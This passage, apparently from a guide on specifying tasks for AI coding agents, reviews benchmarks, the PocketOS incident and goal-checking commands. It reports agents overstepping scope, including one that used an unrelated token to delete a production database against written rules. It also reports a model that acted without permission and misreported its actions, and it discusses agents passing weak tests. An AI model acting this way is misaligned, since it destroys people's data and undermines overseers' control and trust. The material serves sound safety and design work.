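| Intent, clear to vague | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Blast radius, contained to shared | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Part of the fall to 8.6% is to be expected, because the table leaves out agents that stopped to ask, and an agent that acts when "the old one" fits several branches is guessing. It is more worrying that agents still acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest target, down only from 70.9% with an exact one. Multiplying these shares by the rates in the table shows that, across all runs, safe success drops from about 48% to about 5% and oversteps rise from about 23% to about 54%.

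Vague intent did less damage because an agent can often infer the action once it knows the object. Ji and colleagues similarly say that an agent can recover from weak wording when the target is unique.

Even when the request named the target uniquely, the agent went further than necessary in 31.4% of the runs in which it acted. An exact name identifies what the agent should work on but doesn't limit what it may do to it.

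The strangest result is in the bottom row, where wording that signalled a production system made agents hardly any more careful. They acted in 65.5% of runs in the contained setting and 64.0% in the shared one, and outright refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that two levels make a weaker test than four, but behaviour changed little in any of the five configurations.

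### Reading the headline figure

Ji and colleagues report that agents violated at least one boundary in 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27.0 to 46.3% of all runs. Their abstract describes the first range simply as a share "of runs".

| Harness and model | Safe success, all runs | Overstep, all runs | Overstep, runs with an action | Asked a question, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
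| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

Haiku and the mini model are the small, cheap models in their families, and both companies were selling more capable ones by July 2026. The percentages will soon be out of date, but the ordering of the axes is more likely to last, because even a better model can't tell which of several old branches the person had in mind.

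DeepSeek V4 has both the most safe successes and the most oversteps in the table because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked questions. A benchmark that counted only finished jobs would have ranked it first.

Agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer, but the other two axes had no such steady effect. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the share of runs with a question rose from 30.2% at the clearest level of intent to 63.1% at the third, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. It was 42.0% in the contained setting and 47.1% in the shared one. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can list the branches and ask which one. A vague intention gives it less to ask about, and danger alone doesn't point to a missing fact.

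The scoring probably overstates how often the agent oversteps, because it accepts only one correct action per task and counts a defensible alternative against the agent. The containers also lack the colleagues, habits and history that help a real operator work out which release "the bad one" is.

### Local objects and shared controls

Ji and colleagues also sorted the tasks by what the agent acts on. In seven of their nine groups, the agent changes one bounded object, such as a branch, a build folder or a release file. It acted too broadly in 14.4 to 37.6% of runs in those groups. In the other two groups, the agent works through a shared mechanism, and it acted too broadly in 59.8% of runs for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. Safe success fell to 12.6% in the infrastructure group, but the researchers advise treating that group's figures as a trend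 because it has few tasks.

A small job can require an agent to change settings that affect much more. To silence one known alert, the agent edits the rules that govern all alerts, and a rule that is slightly too broad silences others as well. To take one faulty server out of service, it edits the routing that every server depends on.

This is consistent with the blast radius result, where a warning in the request barely changed the agents' behaviour but the structure of the system greatly affected the outcome. A useful sentence in the request would therefore say what must keep working in neighbouring parts of the system ("all other alerts must keep firing") and leave out the adjectives.

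In the sales service, the new download address is a local object, and `check_role`, which guards every report page, is a shared control.

### The PocketOS deletion

A case from April 2026 shows how these gaps combine outside a benchmark. An AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. Crane, the founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane stresses that this was the most expensive model on offer, so the failure can't be blamed on a cheaper one.

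Crane does not quote the request, but he describes the work as a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes.

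A single nine-second call deleted the production data and the backups Railway kept with it. At first, the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild those records from payments, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but disputes Crane's claim that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted and that each one is in effect a master key. He says narrower tokens existed, but Railway's steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate offsite copies and has recovered all the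 data, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway now holds deletions made through its API for 48 hours so that customers can reverse them.

Ji and colleagues cite the case as an example of underspecification because the person meant staging only and the instruction did not enforce that. This is at most part of the explanation, because Crane had written general rules telling the agent never to guess and not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, and the agent did not follow them. He shows the rules on camera in the interview on which ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* is based. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, and the article ends with a pitch for it.

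The published accounts don't show any instruction about what to do when a credential fails, as one did here, or about whether the agent may use other credentials it finds. Few people would think to write "do not delete a volume with the token for web domains", but they could write "change nothing outside staging, and if a login or a token fails, stop and tell me", which covers that case and many others.

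When Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed a deletion in staging would affect only staging. In Zave and Jackson's terms, that guess would be a false piece of domain knowledge, K, that the agent supplied. The explanation is weak evidence, though, because, as ServiceNow points out, an agent can produce a fluent account after the event that has no causal connection with what happened.

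Even so, the account shows a gap in the rule the agent quoted against itself. The rule forbids destructive git commands, which doesn't cover a call to a hosting company's API. A rule that names one tool allows the same result by other means, much as "leave `check_role` as it is" did in the worked example.

A token without delete permission would have been more reliable than any wording. A written limit makes the mistake less likely, but the agent may still make it, and restricted access then caps the damage.

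### A newer model with a weaker sense of scope

OpenAI's experience in September 2026 suggests that this problem can get worse as models improve. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company dropped the model's planned October release after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It had also become less accurate in telling users what it had done.

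Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking the user's permission and turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. It had also improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before the job is done. Jain described the balance between the two as difficult.

DeepSeek V4 showed the same pattern in UnderSpecBench, where it was the agent most inclined to press on and had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps. An agent persistent enough to get past a failing test can also get past a failed login. The comparison is loose because none of the press reports gives a failure rate or describes the tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* notes that OpenAI treats the cancellation as separate from its pause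 in training that month. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company plans to find the cause and build later models on the same base, with training that rewards the correct behaviour. Later models may well do better, but a person writing a request today should still assume that a capable agent will treat getting past an obstacle as part of the job unless told otherwise.

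### What to write first

The two benchmarks lead to different advice. *AM-Bench* recommends stating limits and goals first and inputs afterwards, and it counts the target as part of the context, which it puts last. Ji and colleagues, however, tell users to name the exact target.

The difference comes from the tasks. In the first benchmark, an agent with poor context mostly left the work unfinished, and more than 90% of those runs broke no constraint. In the second, by the time anyone notices a wrong guess, the wrong branch has gone. The target therefore moves up the list whenever the job changes or deletes something that already exists. For most software requests, a reasonable order is:

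1. The outcome, as something a particular person will be able to do or see. Blurring the goal cut success from 76.5% to 25.0% in the first study. Few people omit the outcome altogether, so the gain comes from removing the second reading.
2. The exact name of anything the agent will change or delete, including the branch, the database and the environment. The second study supports this more strongly than any other item, although only with full autonomy and mostly small models.
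3. The limits that the agent could not find in the repository, worded as results that must or must not occur, along with what to do when something blocks the work. The first study supports writing them down because agents so rarely asked about them and the finished work didn't reveal the violations. Its 0% is no estimate of the risk. The advice about obstacles rests on the PocketOS case and on common sense, as neither experiment tested it.
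4. The inputs, if more than one source could plausibly fit. The evidence is the searching and the decoys in the first study.

A limit should go at the top of the request when breaking it would be worse than getting no result, as with exposing the sales figures. Warnings that the system is important or the action is dangerous can go last or be left out, since the second study found that they had almost no effect. If the danger is real, it is better to remove the agent's access.

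The long request from the worked example does well on this list except for the target. It asks the agent to show a manager and a clerk "on the running service" without indicating which one, and an eager agent could put unreviewed code in front of every shop to produce the demonstration. A better version would be:

"Let managers download a month's sales from the report page, using `export_report`. Nobody else should be able to download the file from any address. Work on a new branch and test on the staging service only; don't deploy anything. If a login fails or a permission blocks you, stop and tell me. When you finish, show me a manager downloading the March file from the March page and a clerk being refused at the same address."

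It has no sentence about inputs because `export_report` already reads the same figures as the page.

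## When the agent should ask and when it should assume

The request for the sales service still leaves two policy choices open: whether managers may export the current, unfinished month, and whether the service should record who downloaded what. For each, the agent can ask the person, look for the answer in the repository, or guess. Asking takes the person's time, and guessing may produce something they don't want.

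### The cost of a question and the cost of a mistake

Decision theory has a standard rule for this trade-off, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply to language-model agents. Let b stand for the agent's beliefs about what the user wants, and V(b) for the expected value of the best action it could take on those beliefs. For a possible question q, the agent works out how good its best action would be after each answer, then averages over the answers according to how likely each one is. This average is V_post(b, q). The value of the question is

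VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b)

and the agent should ask if this exceeds c, the cost of the question to the user.

The rule becomes simpler when an answer would settle the matter. If the agent's best guess is wrong with probability p, and a wrong guess costs L more than a right one, the question is worth p × L. The agent should ask when

p × L > c

or equivalently when p > c / L.

The following numbers are invented and are in minutes of the person's time. A question takes five minutes, which covers reading it, remembering the task and replying.

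| Choice | p | L | p × L | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow export of the unfinished month, on a branch the person will review | 50% | 6 | 3 | Assume |
| The same choice, but nobody notices until the accounts department complains | 50% | 120 | 60 | Ask |
| Delete "the old sales table", with two candidates and no backup | 2% | 960 | 19.2 | Ask |
| The same deletion after making and testing a backup | 2% | 15 | 0.3 | Assume |

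The agent should guess about the unfinished month on the review branch but ask before deleting the table without a backup, even though it is far less sure about the month. To delete the table without asking, it would have to be about 99.5% sure (5 / 960 ≈ 0.5%). A rule like "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" gets both cases wrong, because the agent would ask about the month and delete the table without asking.

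A mistaken edit that is easy to reverse does little harm only if somebody notices it. An agent should therefore list any assumption it made in its closing message, which takes one line and makes the user more likely to notice a mistake. Making a backup before a deletion helps even more, because the deletion can then be reversed without the user having to answer a question first.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, where it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. None of the tasks involved code, so the result supports the form of the rule more than any particular threshold for software. The agents in UnderSpecBench did not follow the rule, since signs of a production system hardly changed how often they asked.

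### Looking before asking

The agent can often answer its own question. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of a developer whose agents ask about intended behaviour when the answer is already in the tests or the issue history. They model the search as follows. Let r be the probability that the answer is somewhere in the records, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

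q(k) = r α (1 − α)^k / (1 − r + r (1 − α)^k)

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the repository contains the company's policy on unfinished months, and a 70% chance that one search would find it if it is there. The first search has a 42% chance of success. The next search's chance drops to 22% after one failure and 8% after two, because each failure makes it less likely that the policy is there. One or two searches make sense, but a tenth would waste time.

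While it waits for an answer, the agent can build the link and the download address, which are the same under either policy. It can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can be a reason to ask sooner, since the person can reply in the meantime.

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else the person is doing. Someone who supervises several agents can answer only one at a time, so an agent that asks about something it could have found by searching may delay another that can only ask. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that considers each task separately is optimal. In 864 simulated cases, their policy, which considers tasks in pairs, cut average costs by 18 to 31% compared with three common rules. They assume that every answer is correct and that the agents already know r and α, which real agents would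 have to estimate.

### When ten attempts agree on the wrong program

The hardest number to estimate is p, the chance that the agent has misunderstood. One method is to have the model write the program several times, run every version on the same inputs, and group the versions that give the same outputs. More than one group suggests that the request is ambiguous, and the agent can ask the user about the difference between the groups. ClarifyGPT, a system that generates clarifying questions, works this way.

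*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested whether models write different programs when a request is unclear. One example is task 294 from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, which asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed types. For a list containing 3, 4.5 and a word, the largest number is 4.5, but the largest integer is 3. The exercise's tests expect the largest integer, but the models returned the largest number on every attempt, so comparing the attempts would reveal no ambiguity.

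Richter and Papadakis call it semantic collapse when every sampled program behaves the same way, and detrimental semantic collapse when that shared behaviour is wrong. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on 378 MBPP tasks, 164 HumanEval tasks (also short Python functions) and 182 LiveCodeBench competition problems. They also used versions of these tasks that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. By default, each model made ten attempts per task.

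On average, unclear tasks produced more disagreement. But on 50.3 to 73.0% of the unclear MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of fault, all ten programs behaved identically. All ten were also wrong on 23 to 55% of these tasks, compared with 10 to 16% of the original MBPP tasks. On HumanEval, the rate was about 3% with the original wording and rose by a factor of up to 3.67. On LiveCodeBench, it was 18 to 32% with the original wording and hardly changed, which suggests that difficulty caused more of those failures than unclear wording did.

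When ten independently sampled programs all agree, the chance that the next one differs could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. For n samples, this upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 samples per task, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost more than $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even that many samples can reveal only interpretations that the model itself produces.

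They also simulated the conversations this method is meant to start, using a language model that knew the intended program to play the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, GPT-4.1-mini improved from 36.4% to 51.3%, still 24.5 points below its score on the original wording. Across the unclear benchmarks, the system returned a wrong program without asking any questions on 11% to 49.7% of tasks. When it did ask, it could only ask about differences between its own attempts. For example, if two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the question will be about empty lists.

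These rates may not carry over to current coding agents, because the tasks have artificial faults and no repository to search, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. The calculation still has a problem, though, because an agent's estimate of p can be close to zero when its guess is wrong. This does little harm in a small edit on a branch, but before an irreversible deletion, the agent should ask or make a backup however sure it is. Getting the same result from an agent twice doesn't show that the request was clear.

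### What agents recover by asking

Two benchmarks measure how much agents improve when someone is available to answer their questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts with 500 real bug reports and feature requests from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of Python projects. GPT-4o shortened each one and removed much of the detail. The agents worked in three settings: with the full report, with the short version alone, or with the short version and a simulated user who had the full report and knew which files needed changing.

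When the instructions required agents to ask, all six models solved significantly more tasks than with the shortened report alone, with relative gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B, the weakest model, reached 54% of its own. The shortened reports leave out more code and error messages than naturally vague ones do, so agents may gain less from answers in practice.

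Without that requirement, the agents rarely asked. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either the full or the short report and made questions optional. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the short reports and asked unnecessary ones on 8% of the full reports. When told that asking was critical to success, it reduced those figures to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, with or without this encouragement, and Llama 3.1 asked questions on 93% of the full reports. A sentence inviting questions is therefore worth including, but its effect depends heavily on the model.

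*LHAW*, by Pu, Lee and colleagues at Scale AI, tests newer models on longer jobs. A language model removes one or two pieces of information from a task that agents can normally do. The researchers then run the reduced task several times and label the missing information outcome-critical if the agent always fails, divergent if results vary, and benign if the agent reliably fills it in. The final set has 285 reduced tasks from three benchmarks. Agents run each task with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user.

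The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests the use of external tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair.

| Benchmark and model | Full task | Reduced | Reduced, with user | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
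| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

GPT-5.2's 91% doesn't mean that it did better with a reduced task than with a full one, because several reduced tasks can come from the same original. The comparison with Sonnet 4.5 is more useful. GPT-5.2 did worse than Sonnet when neither could ask questions but better when both could, because it used the chance to ask.

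Vague wording lowered success more than omission in one of LHAW's tests. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on office tasks was 29.6% when the researchers deleted a detail and 19.2% when they replaced it with a phrase such as "the file". They suggest that a deletion can alert the agent to a gap, while a vague phrase leads it to guess confidently. In *AM-Bench*, however, agents did better with an ambiguous goal than with none. A vague goal still gives the agent some idea of the job, but a vague reference to a file can make it think it already knows which file to use.

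### Which answers help most

If the person will answer only a few questions, the agent has to choose them well. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing information does the most harm in software tasks. They sorted the gaps in 112 vague SWE-Bench reports into six categories, then removed one to three categories at a time from complete reports and ran an agent on 700 of the reduced reports. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

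They used Shapley values to estimate how much each category contributes to predicted success, averaged over the possible combinations of the others. Information about the error, such as the message or the line where the program crashed, scored 0.183, implementation details 0.098, and a description of the expected behaviour 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is only a rough guide. The paper also claims that the information people omit most often isn't the most useful, but this is hard to assess because its table and its text give the frequencies for errors and expected behaviour the opposite way round.

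The low score for expected behaviour seems to contradict *AM-Bench*, where removing the goal reduced completion most. *LHAW* also found that removing the goal did the most damage in most of its SWE-Bench Pro results. Its four models solved 57.1 to 64.3% of tasks when the goal was removed and 66.0 to 82.0% when a constraint was removed.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies classify information. *LHAW* counts "the login bug" as part of the goal because it names the thing to fix, whereas *Asking What Matters* would probably count a description of that bug as error information. The type of task matters too. Most bug reports imply the goal, which is to make the failure stop, so "the download should work" adds little to "the download crashes with `KeyError: 'month'` in `to_csv`". The error message also shows the agent where to look. Many *AM-Bench* tasks involve producing something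 new, such as a count or a report, so the agent can't infer the goal from a failure. A bug report should therefore include the exact error, while a request for a new feature should still state the outcome first.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig also trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions before a separate agent began work. They rewarded it for questions that were specific to the report, not already answered there, answerable by the user, and in the more useful categories. They compared it with larger models on 250 reduced reports.

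| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI and GPT-5 performed about equally well, with a gap of three tasks, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. It asked about errors in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. For a bug that added stray spaces to a PDF, CLARITI first asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, which almost any user could supply. GPT-5 asked whether the spaces were explicit or came from the typesetting system's internal spacing.

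It matters a great deal whether the user can answer the agent's questions. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions from training, success fell to 24.4%, close to the result when the agent asked no questions. They think unanswerable questions clutter the agent's context and harm its work.

### What the prompt cannot supply

Improving a model's prompt does not appear to be a good substitute for asking the user about missing requirements. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) tested two prompt optimizers, programs that repeatedly rewrite a model's instructions and keep the versions that score best. GPT-4.1-mini solved 77.0% of complete MBPP tasks but only 33.9% when requirements were removed. The better optimizer raised the lower figure only to 37.8%. Richter and colleagues conclude that missing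 specification has to come from the user.

One optimizer made GPT-4.1-mini worse at handling school maths problems with missing facts. The model originally declined to answer 94.6% of them, which was sensible. After it was optimized for the score, it declined only 15.8%, but wrong guesses replaced the refusals and accuracy only moved from 1.1% to 1.2%.

Richter and colleagues then developed guidelines that list what a user should state for each kind of task. For short functions, the list includes whether the function changes its input, which errors it should raise, and what happens at boundary values. With these guidelines, success on the incomplete MBPP tasks reached 87.6%, higher than with the complete descriptions. However, a language model that could see the correct solution, rather than a user, wrote the prompts that followed the guidelines. The researchers filtered out prompts that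 copied too much of the solution but acknowledge that some leaks may remain, so real users will probably gain less. The guidelines also helped when the model used them as a checklist for what to ask, adding about 33 points after ten turns with a simulated user.

The experiment applies to short prompts with no project behind them, so it doesn't cover details that a coding agent could find in a repository.

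### Attention and unread approvals

The case against frequent questions is that they interrupt people, often for little benefit. Wang and colleagues cite an internal Anthropic study in which employees built tools to sort competing requests from their agents. *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a way to choose which questions coding agents ask, notes that agents may ask about things already covered in the requirements or earlier messages.

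Extra questions also bring diminishing returns. *LHAW* gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of how busy the user was and ran it 300 times under each. The agent asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points in partial task score when it was told the user was very busy. It asked 186 and gained 23.3 points with no description, and asked 266 and gained 25.6 when it was told the user was sitting beside it waiting to help. The first 62 additional questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3.

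An agent that reads the code first asks fewer questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models explored the project and then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per task and obtained nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder with six. Some of Qwen's questions asked where files were, and it often searched for the files again after getting the answer.

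Agents do better when they ask the remaining questions early. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared agents that finished asking before they wrote any code with agents that could keep asking as they worked. One of the two models tested succeeded on 30 tasks only when the questions came first, and on seven only when it could keep asking. For the other model, the counts were 29 and three. One suggested explanation is that late answers repeatedly disrupt decisions the agent has already made.

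People who see too many prompts may also start approving them without reading. The user studies above can't measure this because their users are language models that process every question. If a person reads only a fraction a of the prompts, the value of a question falls to a × p × L. In the deletion example, reading one prompt in five reduces the value from 19.2 minutes to 3.8, less than the five minutes the prompt takes from a person who reads it. The deletion is still as dangerous, so the better response is to add a backup or use a token that cannot delete, and to show fewer trivial prompts elsewhere.

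A question that offers a choice between two outcomes is harder to answer without thinking than "Proceed with export settings?", which is easy to approve unread. In the sales service, the agent should first search for a policy and for any existing download log. If it finds neither, it can send one message before it starts: "Should the current month be available before accounts closes it, or only afterwards? Should the service record each download, or keep no record?" It can choose the file name itself and mention it at the end.

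## Writing the check that decides when the work is done

In the basic agent loop, the turn ends when the model replies without calling a tool, whether or not the job is done. Claude Code and Codex now both have a `/goal` command that keeps the agent working until a condition set by the user holds. The hard part is then to get the condition, and any tests it relies on, right.

### How the goal commands work

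In Claude Code, the user types `/goal` followed by a condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass". Anthropic documents the steps that follow:

1. The agent starts work immediately, with the condition as its request.
2. When the agent ends a turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second model, a small and fast one.
3. The second model returns a short reason and one of three verdicts: met, not yet met, or impossible.
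4. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance. Otherwise, Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved or failed.

The second model can't run commands or open files. It sees a test result only if the agent ran the tests and the output is in the conversation. If the agent gets a pass and then edits the code again, the old pass is still in the conversation. Anthropic therefore tells users to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. Users who want a stricter check can attach a script through a setting called a Stop hook. The script runs at the same point and reads the test results directly.

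According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, Codex stores the goal with the thread, meaning one conversation along with the files the agent has read and the commands it has run, so the goal stays available however long the session becomes. When a turn ends with nothing else pending and budget remaining, Codex prompts the model to continue. The prompt requires the model to check the goal against concrete evidence, such as changed files, test results or benchmark output, before marking it complete. Only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear a goal, and running out of budget doesn't count as completing it.

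In Codex, the model that did the work also audits it, but it can reopen any file and rerun any test. Claude Code uses a separate judge that didn't write the code but can read only the conversation. The agent in the cattrs case had classed an overwritten field as still "preserved", so it would probably have approved its own work. A separate judge might have caught the mistake or accepted the agent's explanation. Neither company gives an error rate for its check.

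### What a condition should contain

OpenAI lists six parts of a strong goal, and Anthropic lists three.

| OpenAI | Anthropic | In the sales service |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: what should be true at the end | One measurable end state | Managers can download the month they are viewing |
| Verification surface: the test, benchmark or output that proves it | A stated check | The test suite passes |
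| Constraints: what must not get worse | Constraints on the way there | Nobody else can download the file |
| Boundaries: which files, tools and data the agent may use | – | A new branch and the staging service |
| Iteration policy: how to choose the next attempt | – | Record what failed and why |
| Blocked stop condition: when to give up and report | – | A login or permission fails |

Anthropic separately suggests limiting turns or time. OpenAI's last three parts matter more for a goal than for an ordinary request because the person isn't there between turns to redirect the agent.

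OpenAI's example of a weak goal is "Improve performance". Its stronger version is to bring p95 latency, the time within which 95% of requests finish, below 120 milliseconds on a named benchmark while the correctness tests keep passing. With the stronger goal, an agent can detect that its work is unfinished if it has only cut latency from 180 to 135 milliseconds, or if it has reached 110 by breaking a test. A goal can also be too narrow. Given "Fix the failing checkout test", the agent starts looking in the wrong place if the fault is in another package that the checkout depends on.

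### A condition for `export_report`

A goal with all six parts might read:

```text
/goal Managers can download the month shown on the report page,
using export_report, and nobody else can download the file from
any address. Prove it by writing tests in tests/test_export.py
and running the full test suite, which must exit 0. Don't change
any existing test. Work on a new branch and on staging only.
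After each failed attempt, note what failed and why. If a login
or permission blocks you, or after 20 turns, stop and report.
```

It still allows several bad results. The agent writes the new tests itself, so the suite can pass with a test that only confirms that the server responded, even if the file is empty.

The clause "nobody else ... from any address" is a negative claim, which test downloads can't prove. The second model will have evidence of only one clerk being refused at one address, and will have to either accept that or send the agent back for proof that can't exist. Web frameworks of this kind can print their table of addresses, so the person could instead write the condition as "List every address that leads to `export_report`, and show a clerk being refused at each one." This still depends on the agent tracing the calls correctly, but a reader can check the list.

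Another sentence deals with stale results: "Run the full suite after your last edit and show the output." The two policy choices, on the unfinished month and on logging, also need a sentence each.

None of these additions improves the tests. A condition that ends with "the tests pass" is only as good as the tests.

### Tests that are too weak and tests that are too strict

A test is too weak if a program the person would reject can pass it, and too strict if a program the person would accept can fail it.

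This test for the sales service is too weak:

```python
def test_export(manager):
    response = manager.get("/reports/2026-03/export")
    assert response.status_code == 200
```

Status 200 means that the server answered normally. An empty spreadsheet passes, and so does a file with January's figures.

This one is too strict:

```python
def test_export_name(manager):
    response = manager.get("/reports/2026-03/export")
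    assert "sales_2026_03.csv" in response.headers["Content-Disposition"]
```

It rejects a perfectly good export that the agent has named `2026-03-sales.csv`. The person never asked for a particular name.

The first test can accept an empty file, and it is also too strict because it assumes a particular address. If the agent puts a correct download somewhere else, with a proper permission check, the test rejects it.

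Adding tests can exclude more wrong programs, but it can't readmit a correct program that an existing test rejects. Code that has to pass two tests must be in both T₁ and T₂, the sets of programs that pass each test, and that overlap can't be larger than either set. To fix a test that is too strict, someone has to rewrite or remove it.

A better test works the way a manager does:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("month", ["2026-02", "2026-03"])
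def test_download(manager, clerk, month):
    link = download_link(manager.get(f"/reports/{month}"))
    assert rows(manager.get(link)) == EXPECTED[month]
    assert not has_sales(clerk.get(link))
```

The test opens the page, follows whatever download link is there, and compares the file's contents with figures a person has entered for two different months. The code can use any address and file name. Code that always exports March now fails. The test still can't detect a second, unprotected address.

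Both faults do more damage when an agent keeps trying until something passes. Suppose each attempt is right with probability c, right code passes with probability s, and wrong code passes with probability w. If attempts are independent, the share of accepted code that is right is

c·s / (c·s + (1 − c)·w)

and the average number of attempts before one passes is 1 / (c·s + (1 − c)·w). The numbers below are invented.

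| Case | c | s | w | Accepted code that is right | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat weak test | 30% | 100% | 20% | 68% | 2.3 |
| The same test, but also too strict | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 5.0 |
| Somewhat weak test, very hard task | 1% | 100% | 20% | 5% | 4.8 |

Strictness wastes time and also makes a pass less trustworthy, because the test rejects right answers while still accepting wrong ones. The last row is more worrying because right answers are so rare that nearly everything the test accepts is wrong, even though the test is exactly as weak as in the first row.

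Real attempts aren't independent. An agent reads the failure message and tries again, which should make right answers more likely, but it can also learn what the test looks for. (An agent may exploit a weak test deliberately, but nothing in this calculation requires it to.)

### Program repair before language models

Researchers encountered the situation in the last row well before coding agents existed, in their work on automated program repair. Repair systems took a program with a bug and a set of tests, at least one of which failed. They generated many edited versions of the program and kept any that passed every test. GenProg, one of the best known, edited programs by deleting statements or by copying and moving statements from elsewhere in the same program. Beyond the tests, it had little information about what the program was for.

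In 2015, Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. Their paper, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found that the overwhelming majority were wrong and that most amounted to deleting functionality, with some of the deletions opening security holes.

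In the sales service, for example, suppose the export crashes on any month that includes a refund, and the only test for the bug checks that the export no longer crashes. A patch that skips refunds would pass, and so would one that returns before reading any sales. Deletion is one of the simplest edits a search can make, and test suites usually do far more to check that features work than to check that they are still there.

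Many of the reported patches had not actually passed even the existing tests. Some test scripts checked only whether the program exited without an error and ignored its output.

To show how little the more elaborate edits had contributed, Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that could do nothing except remove functionality. It found at least as many correct patches as each of the earlier systems. (Now and then, deleting code is the right fix.)

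These rates don't carry over to current agents, which can read the code, the bug report and the documentation, and are right far more often. But a better agent doesn't improve the test. If someone gives it a crash and a test for that crash, the test will pass whether the agent keeps the feature or removes it, so the outcome depends on what the agent infers.

### Auditing SWE-bench Verified

Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 found the opposite fault in tests that the industry had relied on. The first covers SWE-bench Verified. *Ambig-SWE* also used its 500 problems, which come from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives the issue report and the unfixed code but never sees the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, and others check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

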